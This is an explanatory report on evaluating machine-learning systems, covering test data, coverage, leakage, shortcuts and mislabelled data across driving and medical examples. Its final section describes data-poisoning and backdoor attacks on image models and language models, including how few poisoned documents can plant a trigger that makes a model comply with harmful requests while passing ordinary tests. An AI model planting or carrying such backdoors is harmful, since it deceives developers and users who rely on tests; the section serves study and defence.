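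However, a test set that matches the real proportions can hide failures on less common cases. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes a factory where 80% of metal parts are blue and 20% are red. An inspection system could score 80% on a random sample while getting every red part wrong. If the test set had equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% would guarantee at least 60% on red parts, but it would no longer predict accuracy on the production line.

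Weighting the results by operating shares, as in the shuttle's forecast, lets developers oversample a hazard and still predict performance in real operation. Each test image counts p(c)/q(c) times, so an image from an overrepresented condition counts for less than one. The random error in the resulting forecast has a standard deviation, called the standard error, of

SE = √( Σ p(c)² × m(c) × (1 − m(c)) / n(c) )

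where m(c) is the miss rate and n(c) the number of test images in condition c. The table compares three hypothetical test sets of 20,000 images for the shuttle, with one pedestrian per image. It takes the shuttle's miss rates as true and assumes that the images are independent. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Test set | Wet-night images | Standard error of the 4% wet-night miss rate | Standard error of the 0.295% overall miss rate |
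|---|---|---|---|
| Present mix | 100 | 1.96 | 0.070 |
| Operating shares | 600 | 0.80 | 0.038 |
| 50% dry day, 18% wet day, 19% dry night, 13% wet night | 2,600 | 0.38 | 0.032 |

The third mix overrepresents wet nights more than fourfold, yet after reweighting it gives the best overall forecast and the best estimate for wet nights. Performance varies so little across dry-day images that the developers can do without many of them.

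Reweighting can't make up for a condition with no images. It also assumes that the images within each condition are typical of it. If all 2,600 wet-night images showed drizzle, reweighting them would provide no evidence about heavy rain. Wiesbrock recommends dividing conditions until the system is equally likely to fail on any example within a category, but admits that developers can rarely do this systematically.

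The case for matching operating proportions is weaker for training data. Wiesbrock wants it to match them too, but Hawkins asked for equal numbers of every road sign. In a pilot study, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that skewed frequencies of value combinations in training data sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and that adding data did not necessarily remove the effect. They used one dataset and several classical algorithms, so the results may not apply to image detectors, but they are a good reason to try several training mixes and compare them on a fixed test set.

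### Covering combinations

A dataset can match the target on each condition separately and still lack a dangerous combination of conditions. A version of the shuttle's dataset with 67% dry days, 18% wet days, 15% dry nights and no wet nights would have exactly the right shares of wet roads and darkness. It would pass Stefani and colleagues' test of representativeness, because they compare one variable at a time. They leave combinations to a separate check for completeness.

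Software testers have long had a way to check combinations without trying them all. A test set is pairwise complete if it contains every pair of values from any two conditions at least once. More generally, *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines t-way coverage as

number of t-way combinations in the data / number of valid t-way combinations

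The shuttle's completeness requirement used light, road surface, distance and position. These conditions have 24 full combinations but only 30 pairs of values, and six images are enough to include every pair:

| Light | Road | Distance | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry | Under 10 m | At a crossing |
| Night | Wet | Under 10 m | Away from a crossing |
| Day | Wet | 10 to 20 m | At a crossing |
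| Night | Dry | 10 to 20 m | Away from a crossing |
| Day | Dry | 20 to 30 m | Away from a crossing |
| Night | Wet | 20 to 30 m | At a crossing |

Pairwise coverage is 100%, although 18 of the 24 full combinations are missing. No image shows a pedestrian 10 to 20 metres away on a wet night.

One example of each combination is also less useful for a learned model than for ordinary software. Many conventional faults appear every time the triggering combination occurs, so one test can reveal them. Lanus and colleagues point out that a model learns from repetition, so a combination that appears once in training may have no effect on it. The shuttle's requirement therefore specifies at least 50 images of each combination. A test set built for coverage does not contain combinations in realistic proportions. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) reports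 that as testers moved from pairs to combinations of three and four, their selections resembled the original data less. Such a set needs reweighting before its average score can be used to predict performance in operation.

Even very large datasets can have poor coverage. In a companion paper, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues from the DLR team divided a vertical collision-avoidance system's altitude, climb rate and time to closest approach into 192,000 combinations. Their 1.97 million rows of simulation data filled only 3.36% of these. The low figure is no surprise, because the simulations had been run for other purposes.

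The team then removed combinations in which the aircraft could not collide in the remaining time or were already moving apart. That left 76,416 combinations, but coverage fell to 2.62% because more than two-thirds of the combinations the data filled were among those removed. The calculation also produces a list of the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

The second exclusion is debatable. Aircraft that are moving apart are safe only if the system doesn't tell one to turn back towards the other, and tests should check whether it would. The DLR team also stress that a filled combination shows only that someone tested it, not that the model gave the right answer.

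Coverage can help predict whether a model will work somewhere new. The 2022 paper on combinatorial testing proposes measuring the share of combinations in the new data that are absent from the training data. Slides from a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) workshop apply this measure to datasets from Northern and Southern California. A model trained on the smaller northern dataset lost no performance on the larger southern one. Only 2% of the pairs in the southern data were missing from the northern data, whereas 12% of the pairs in the northern data were missing from the southern data. One comparison is not much evidence that coverage predicts performance, but it shows that a larger dataset can have worse coverage.

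### Keeping test data independent

A test set whose proportions exactly match the operating conditions is still misleading if the model was trained on information it wouldn't have in operation. This is called data leakage, and it usually makes test scores too high.

The simplest form of data leakage is a duplicate image in both the training and validation sets. Related images can cause the same problem. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector whose developers had 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The developers split the X-rays at random, so some patients appeared in both sets, and the model could recognise features of those patients. When the developers later kept each patient's X-rays in the same set, performance fell.

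In driving data, recordings of the same place may be like records of the same patient in medical data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) points out that two widely used collections, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, keep each recorded sequence within one set but include sequences from the same streets in both the training and test sets. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that 89.6% of test scenes in NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for systems that plan a car's path, lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

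To measure the effect, the researchers trained each system twice, once on the original training set and once on a set from separate areas. They compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The three systems that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when trained on separate areas. A planner without sensors, which can't recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points. For one of the three sensor-based systems, the gap was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed the same spot and 0.7 elsewhere. Some systems trained on the original set predicted roads outside the camera's view.

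There is some evidence against memorisation. Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and saw no drop on a benchmark that includes artificially re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated the test with recorded scenes, two systems lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in other cities. Poh and colleagues did not test whether their result holds for re-rendered scenes.

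How the developers of the hypothetical shuttle should separate training and test data depends on the claim they want to make. If the shuttle will always follow the same route, testing it on familiar streets is realistic, and they should separate the data by date so that the same pedestrians and parked cars don't appear in both sets. If they want to sell it to another town, they need test streets that don't appear in the training data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes separating data by place and by time, and using software to find similar images across the two sets.

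Developers can also leak test information into training, for example by setting the shuttle's brightness correction from the average of all images, including the test images. The same happens if they look at the test results and adjust the model until it passes. Schweighofer and colleagues would prevent the development team from inspecting the test data at all.

### How many images are enough

Even with independent images, a good score on a small test can be luck. Schweighofer and colleagues consider a classifier that must exceed 90% accuracy. A classifier whose true accuracy is exactly 90% would get at least 94 out of 100 examples right about 12% of the time. It would get at least 188 out of 200 right, which is also 94%, only 3% of the time, below the usual 5% significance level.

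The shuttle's wet-night estimate is even weaker, because four misses in 100 images are compatible with a true miss rate between about 1% and 10%. That uncertainty alone means the overall miss rate could be between 0.21% and 0.47%.

Suppose the developers retrain the shuttle and it makes no mistakes on 100 new wet-night images. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of that result is (1 − m)¹⁰⁰. This probability is 5% when m is about 3%, so the developers can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 3%. This is an example of the rule of three, which says that after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody has yet observed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating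 safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age.

To show that the shuttle misses no more than 0.1% of pedestrians on wet nights, as on dry days, the developers would need about 3,000 independent wet-night images with no misses. If they sampled images in proportion to how often the shuttle operates in each condition, they would have to collect 100,000 images to get that many from wet nights.

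Only a very good detector would be likely to process those 3,000 images without a miss. One with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would have a 22% chance of doing so. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the size of a test that allows some failures. For a 5% risk of rejecting this detector and a 5% risk of accepting one with a miss rate of 0.1%, the formula gives about 31,500 images.

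All of these figures assume independence, but consecutive video frames aren't independent. At ten frames a second, the shuttle could record 100 images of the same pedestrian in ten seconds. If 100 images came from ten drives, and the detector either found everyone or missed everyone on each drive, they would count as only ten trials. A perfect score would then limit the miss rate to about 26% rather than 3%. Poh and colleagues allow for this correlation by resampling whole drives instead of single scenes when they calculate the uncertainty in their results.

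## Finding failures that an average score hides

A test set can have the right proportions, enough images and no overlap with the training data, and still produce a misleading average score. Within one condition, the model may do much worse on a group of cases that nobody has labelled as a group. It may rely on a shortcut, a cue that usually appears with the right answer but is not part of it. The labels may also be wrong, or may record something other than what the developers want to know. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare hospitals and re-examine patients' images.

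### Groups within a category

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for unrecognised groups of cases inside a labelled category that affect how well a model works. One model it examines, which detects hip fractures in X-rays, found 98.1% of 643 fractures but only about 90% of the 38 that a radiologist had classed as subtle. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but about a third of the misses, and they are presumably the ones a doctor most needs help with.

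A specialist can look for such groups by listing them in advance and labelling the test cases, as the radiologist did here, but will miss any group that isn't on the list. A reviewer can instead search the model's errors for a pattern, but can easily overlook a rare one. Software can also cluster cases that the model represents similarly and compare the clusters' error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that this worked on one collection of X-rays and failed on another. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can fail because training tends to make a network insensitive to differences in how an image was taken, so the clusters may not separate images that differ in that way.

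Results for small groups need confidence intervals. With only 38 subtle fractures, the true detection rate could be from about 75% to 97%. Suppose that 20 of the invented shuttle's 100 wet-night images show people under umbrellas, and that three of the four misses are among them. The miss rate is 15% with umbrellas (95% interval 3 to 38%) and about 1% without (0 to 7%), so the intervals overlap. If umbrellas made no difference, at least three of the four misses would fall in that group about 2.5% of the time. But the strength of this evidence depends on how many groups the developers checked. Among 20 unrelated groups of that size, chance would produce at least one such pattern about 40% of the time. The developers should therefore treat the umbrella effect as a hypothesis and test it on new images.

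### Cues that accompany the answer

A radiologist who reviewed the errors of a chest X-ray model found that many of the missed cases of pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The model had partly learned to recognise the treatment. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured the effect by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with drains and 0.77 on cases without.

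Four in five of the pneumothoraces in the test set had already been treated with a drain, but the untreated cases are the ones that threaten a patient's life. That proportion may well be normal in a hospital, so matching the test set to operating conditions would not have exposed the problem.

A shortcut can also come from combining datasets. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and an Indiana hospital network. They trained models on X-rays from the first two sources and held out the Indiana X-rays to test them at a new site.

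| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Both, 10,000 patients each, pneumonia in 5% at each | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Both, 10,000 patients each, pneumonia in 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The 0.931 is suspicious because the same model scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1% of NIH's, so a model could score well by identifying which hospital an image came from. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two sources, partly from metal markers that technicians place in the corner of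 the image.

The last two rows are the best evidence that the models used this cue. They have the same number of patients and the same overall rate of pneumonia, but making the hospital more predictive of pneumonia raised the internal score and lowered the external one. However, the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays from Indiana showed pneumonia. For example, the 0.815 has a 95% interval of 0.745 to 0.885.

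Researchers can also remove a suspected cue and see whether the score falls. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions about medical images. They selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 66% correctly with the picture and 38% without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers suspected that the wrong options were giving clues, so they replaced those options with ones from unrelated questions. GPT-5's score without the picture then fell to 20%.

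GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and its 28-point gain from seeing the pictures shows that it did use them. The test is at least as much at fault, and the flaw is hard to remove. *NeuroQA* (2026), a set of questions about brain scans, balanced the answers and removed lopsided question templates, but text alone was still enough to score 49.4%. Guessing gives 39.5%, and clinicians averaged 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions.

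If nearly all the pedestrians in the shuttle's training images stood at striped crossings, the detector might rely on the stripes. The developers could edit the stripes out of some test images and count the extra misses. The editing itself might cause misses, so they should also edit a similar area elsewhere in each image as a control. Photographing the same people at a crossing and away from one would avoid that problem.

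### Wrong labels

Suppose each of 20,000 test images for the shuttle has a yes-or-no label for whether it shows a pedestrian, and 2% of these labels are wrong at random. A model that makes no errors will disagree with about 400 labels and score 98%. A model that is wrong on 0.1% of images will disagree with about 419. The count varies by chance by about 20 from one test set to another, so the test can't separate the two models or verify a safety target of 0.1% error.

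Subtracting the label errors doesn't solve this. If the developers relabelled a random sample of 500 images and found ten wrong labels, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 3.6%, but they would need to know it to within much less than 0.1 percentage points.

Re-examining every image on which the model and the label disagree is more useful. It requires checking only about 420 images and finds every model error that the label doesn't share. If the errors were independent, the whole set would probably contain no more than one or two shared errors. But if an annotator overlooked a figure in a dark doorway, the model is likely to miss it too. The developers therefore also need to relabel a random sample of the agreements, without showing the annotators the earlier answers. By the rule of three, finding no shared errors in 3,000 agreements would put an upper limit of about 0.1% on the rate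 of such errors, which is as much error as the target allows in total.

Honest label errors often cluster. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe a radiologist's review of MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. The original labels marked 92% of fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. A model trained on MURA had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 on degenerative disease. Some of that gap probably comes from the labels rather than the model. The researchers doubt that the gap would harm patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent.

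### Labels that stand for something else

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, developed a model to predict sepsis using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three US health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways. Epic dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians would recognise, which is of little use for patients whose sepsis they miss.

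In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and others at Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, using a definition of sepsis closer to the official ones. The model's AUC was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64), whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more patients with sepsis, and would leave the AUC unchanged.

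Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 sets of results for this first version and found an average AUC of 0.65, with a range of 0.54 to 0.72 across hospitals.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had made this adjustment (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version did better than the old one at every site. But the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a threshold copied from another hospital could be badly wrong. Even at each site's own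 threshold, 74 to 87% of flagged encounters did not involve sepsis.

Two features of the study probably make the model look better than it is. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, and these patients made up 10 to 30% of sepsis cases. Their definition of sepsis also still requires a clinician to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so untreated sepsis doesn't count. Even so, the second version is clearly an improvement, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first in August 2025.

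### New hospitals and different patients

Testing at a new site can reveal shortcuts and local labelling habits without anyone guessing what they are. *BenchX* (2026) compared tumour detectors on six outside collections of patients using F1, a score that falls with both missed tumours and false alarms. The highest F1 for any patient group was about 70 to 74% in three collections and 30 to 35% in the other three. No detector was best for every group.

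A model can perform worse at a new site even when that site is much like the ones it was trained on. In *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, researchers trained models to identify respiratory infections using data from six of seven hospitals in Sichuan, China, and tested them on the seventh, leaving out each hospital in turn. The average AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.77 in internal tests, although all seven hospitals used the same surveillance protocol and laboratory workflow.

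However, some models lose no accuracy on outside data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy was 96.4% in internal tests and 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, India, alongside a speech model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. Developers can't tell whether a model will lose accuracy on outside data until they test it there, which only 21 of the 169 AI studies covered by *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* did.

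A model's score at a new site is also an average, so it can hide the same problems. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) divides each hospital's patients into those who resemble the patients in the development data and those who don't. The model did markedly worse on the dissimilar patients at all five hospitals, and they made up a substantial share of the total at three.

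Differences between groups also need interpretation. The model in *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* detects obstructed airways from chest X-rays. Its detection rate was 32 percentage points lower in Asian patients than in White patients, and 46 points lower at ages 18 to 44 than at 65 to 74. Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The model also raised fewer false alarms in these groups, so a lower threshold for them might catch some of the missed cases.

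### Searching for weak scenarios with synthetic images

Testers can also search for failures by adding what a test set lacks. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, use measures of data quality to decide what to add, and count an addition as useful if it lowers the model's score. Their stop-sign recogniser missed 3.33% of signs in a standard German collection. The collection did not cover snow, so they added artificial snow to the images, and the miss rate rose to 32.6%.

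Sahu and Carlan's second model marks railway tracks and other objects in images taken from trains and trams. The dataset contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, which is 99.7% pairwise coverage. Coverage was this high only because the labels, which included sunny, rainy and cloudy weather, left out fog. When they added artificial fog to the images, the average overlap between the regions the model marked and the correct ones fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

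These results are a good reason to collect images of real snow and fog. They are poor estimates of risk, because Sahu and Carlan did not compare their artificial weather with real weather and leave open whether synthetic test data can replace real data. In one test, they generated images to trigger patterns of activity inside the network that the original images had not, and the recogniser missed 98.33% of the signs. That figure has little bearing on safety without evidence that a camera could record such images.

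Adding synthetic fog to an existing image changes nothing else, so any drop in the score must come from the fog. A simulator can show a child running in front of the shuttle at night, with an exact label and no danger to anyone. But filling gaps with synthetic data can create new ones. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* describes evidence that image generators under-represent darker skin and can produce skin images that are unreliable for diagnosis.

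If most of the shuttle's training images of pedestrians on wet nights came from a simulator, the detector might learn to associate the simulator's rendering style with people. The developers should therefore include synthetic wet-night scenes without pedestrians, and keep real images for the final test. They should also check that the detector misses synthetic pedestrians about as often as real ones, although this check would be weak with only 100 real wet-night images so far.

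### Whether larger training sets solve the problem

A larger and more varied training set often helps, but it doesn't make these failures disappear. In the pneumonia study, the model trained on both hospitals had an inflated internal score but still had the highest AUC in Indiana, though the intervals are too wide to be sure that it was better. *nnFoundation* (2026) reports that pretraining a model for outlining structures in 3D medical scans raised its average overlap with the correct outlines from 0.595 to 0.637 on 25 outside datasets, when developers then trained it on a tenth of the data available for each. However, the standard deviation between datasets stayed at about 0.27, so a hospital still couldn't infer its own result from the average.

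Large models can also retain the cues that Zech and colleagues found. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten general-purpose models for analysing tissue samples and found that all of them strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. When classifiers built on these models got the type of cancer wrong, the errors were traceable to images of other cancers from the same centre.

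Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, explain why a dataset's size alone may not help. In simulation, three models trained on a collection of more than a million robot recordings were told to put a spoon on a towel. They instead picked up a Coke can, which is a task from a different part of the collection. The collection combines many smaller datasets, each with a narrow range of tasks and camera positions, so a model can use the look of a scene to predict the task.

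For two equally large datasets that share no tasks or viewpoints, Xing and colleagues measure how much the viewpoint reveals about the task by

I = 4 / (C + 4)

I ranges from 0, when the viewpoint gives no information about the task, to 1, when it determines the task completely. C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets, measured in bits. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and I is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, and task and viewpoint are independent within each dataset, C is 8 and I is 1/3. The number of recordings doesn't appear in the formula. I can fall to 0 if the datasets share tasks and viewpoints.

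Suppose the shuttle's developers buy 10,000 wet-night images taken outside a busy theatre in a second town. Nearly all of them show a pedestrian, while the developers' own wet-night images mostly show empty streets. The detector could then learn to treat the second town's street lamps as a sign that a pedestrian is present. A few hundred images of empty streets in the second town and of pedestrians in the first might help more than another 10,000 from outside the theatre.

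## How poisoned training data changes a model

The street lamps outside the theatre could give the shuttle's detector a false cue by accident. An attacker can plant such a cue by adding or altering training examples. An accidental fault appears whenever its conditions occur in operation, but an attacker can design a planted fault to stay hidden until they choose to trigger it.

### What attackers aim for

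NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies poisoning by its aim. An availability attack makes the whole model worse, so that its owner can't use it. In an early example, researchers added long sequences of words from ordinary email to the spam used to train a filter, and the filter then marked more ordinary email as spam. A targeted attack changes the model's answer on a few inputs the attacker chose in advance. A backdoor attack changes its answer on any input that contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a mark on a road sign.

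Deleting pedestrian boxes at random from the invented shuttle's training images would be an availability attack, and it would probably raise the miss rate in all four conditions. A targeted attack might make the detector miss people in front of one bus shelter. A backdoor might make it miss anyone carrying a bag with a certain pattern, in any location.

NIST considers availability attacks usually detectable because they cause a large drop in standard performance measures. Detecting that drop requires correct test labels, which the developers wouldn't have if they drew their test images from the same tampered batch.

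### Why a backdoor passes ordinary tests

Attackers design backdoors so that the model still scores well on ordinary tests. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), Fendley, Staley and colleagues list normal performance on clean data among the measures of a successful attack, because a drop would raise suspicion.

Suppose one pedestrian in 100,000 happens to carry the patterned bag, and the shuttle fails to detect any of them. A random test set of 20,000 images with one pedestrian each has an 18% chance of including such a person, and if it included one, that miss would look like any other. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the developers would need about 300,000 images. The backdoor would raise the forecast miss rate from 0.295% to about 0.296%.

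But an attacker can ensure that the trigger appears by carrying the bag in front of the shuttle or giving it to someone else. A forecast based on how often a trigger appears naturally therefore can't put an upper limit on the risk from a backdoor.

Checking labels may not help either. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that poisoned examples with wrong labels are obvious on close inspection. In a clean-label attack, however, every altered example has the label a careful annotator would give it. For the shuttle, the examples might be pictures of empty streets, correctly labeled as empty, that all contain the same unusual object. If the detector learned to associate that object with empty streets, it might miss a pedestrian standing next to the object.

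Clean-label attacks are generally weaker than attacks with wrong labels, according to *HalluProbe* (2026). *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) gives a likely reason, which is that a model can predict a correct label from the ordinary content of the image and ignore the trigger. But an attacker who can't control the labels has no alternative. NIST gives the example of malware detectors, where attackers can submit files to a shared collection but antivirus software assigns the labels.

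### How poison can enter

Developers first pretrain large language models on huge collections of text, mostly from the public web, then fine-tune them on smaller sets of examples that shape their behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset. An attacker could also infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning examples, though the paper notes that researchers have studied this route less.

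An attacker can also publish a poisoned dataset and wait for developers to download it. *CBV* (2026) considers an attacker who knows nothing about the models that people will train on the data. Fendley and colleagues count more than 100,000 public datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The site also hosts finished models, which somebody may have tampered with before uploading. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026), Goh, Liu and colleagues warn that a hospital could adapt a tampered model with its own clean records without removing the hidden fault.

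Attackers may also be able to poison users' ratings of a chatbot's answers, which developers use to train it. This may take more effort. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoning less than about 5% of the ratings failed to create a backdoor that worked on every request.

Systems that learn from their own operation can also be poisoned. NIST describes industrial plants where engineers retrain attack detectors on recent sensor readings to keep up with gradual changes. An attacker who imitates the readings of a corrupted sensor during retraining can teach the detector to accept them. If the shuttle's developers retrained it every month on its own recordings, anyone along the route could influence what it learned.

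The fact that attackers could poison training data does not show that they have. Attackers have targeted finished AI systems. NIST reports that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, but these attempts used masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, and did not touch the training data. The poisoning results from Souly, Clarke and their colleagues come from laboratory demonstrations in which researchers poisoned their own training sets, so they do not measure how often poisoning happens outside the laboratory.

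### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger training sets are harder to poison. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough regardless of the training set's size.

Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data per parameter, but gave some models of the two smaller sizes half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained a model on each combination three times. The documents associated a trigger phrase with gibberish, so a backdoored model would write normally until the phrase appeared and then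 produce nonsense. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the generated text, or how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger.

Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data produced a working backdoor at every model size tested, but adding 100 did not. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means noticeably degraded text. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, with no clear effect on the result. The table compares these 250 documents, which average 1,680 tokens each, with the number an attacker would need to reach 0.1% of the training data.

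| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how often the backdoor worked, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests that contained no trigger or only a similar phrase, and it scored about the same on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned without poisoned data. The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-3.5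 Turbo, an old OpenAI model that they fine-tuned through the company's public service.

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. The backdoor then faded slowly during at least 1,700 further training steps on clean data. The rate depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through training, but they draw no general rule from only three comparisons.

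If an attack takes a fixed number of images, limiting unverified images to a percentage of the dataset gives less protection as the dataset grows. A 1% limit would allow the shuttle's developers 200 unverified images in their set of 20,000, but 10,000 in a set of a million. A larger dataset also tends to draw on more sources, any of which an attacker might control. Even a filter that removed 99% of poisoned documents at random would only raise the number an attacker has to plant from 250 to 25,000, well below the 155,000 in the table.

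However, the figure of 250 documents applies to one very simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy for a model to learn and easy for clinic staff to notice. A plausible but wrong drug dose would be more dangerous, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether teaching a model to produce one takes more documents. They also did not test models with more than 13 billion parameters. Nor did they check whether backdoors from pretraining survive the full fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. The figure also cannot be used to estimate how many images it would take to put a backdoor in a pedestrian detector.

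### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data did little to weaken a backdoor, but Clarke and colleagues found cases in which it makes a backdoor much stronger.

Their clearest example for perception is a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They fine-tuned it on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7". They also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without that patch. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training set raised this rate to 60.5%, while the network classified at most 0.3% of images without the patch as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate for patched images from 9.8% to 6.2%.

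In this experiment, the network almost always mistook a patched digit from 0 to 4 for a 7, with or without the extra clean images. Adding those images made the backdoor work on digits that nobody had poisoned as well.

In a test on the language model Qwen3-8B, poisoned training data had no visible effect until the researchers added clean data. They told one copy of the model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy trained on those lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the second copy gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training does not explain the change, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect. None of the lists contained a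 German word, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up such a trait from seemingly unrelated output if it starts as a copy of the model that produced that output.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that contrast is responsible. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can associate German with the task of writing number lists. Clean lists without the name break that association and leave the name as the better predictor. They express this in a simple model:

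L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

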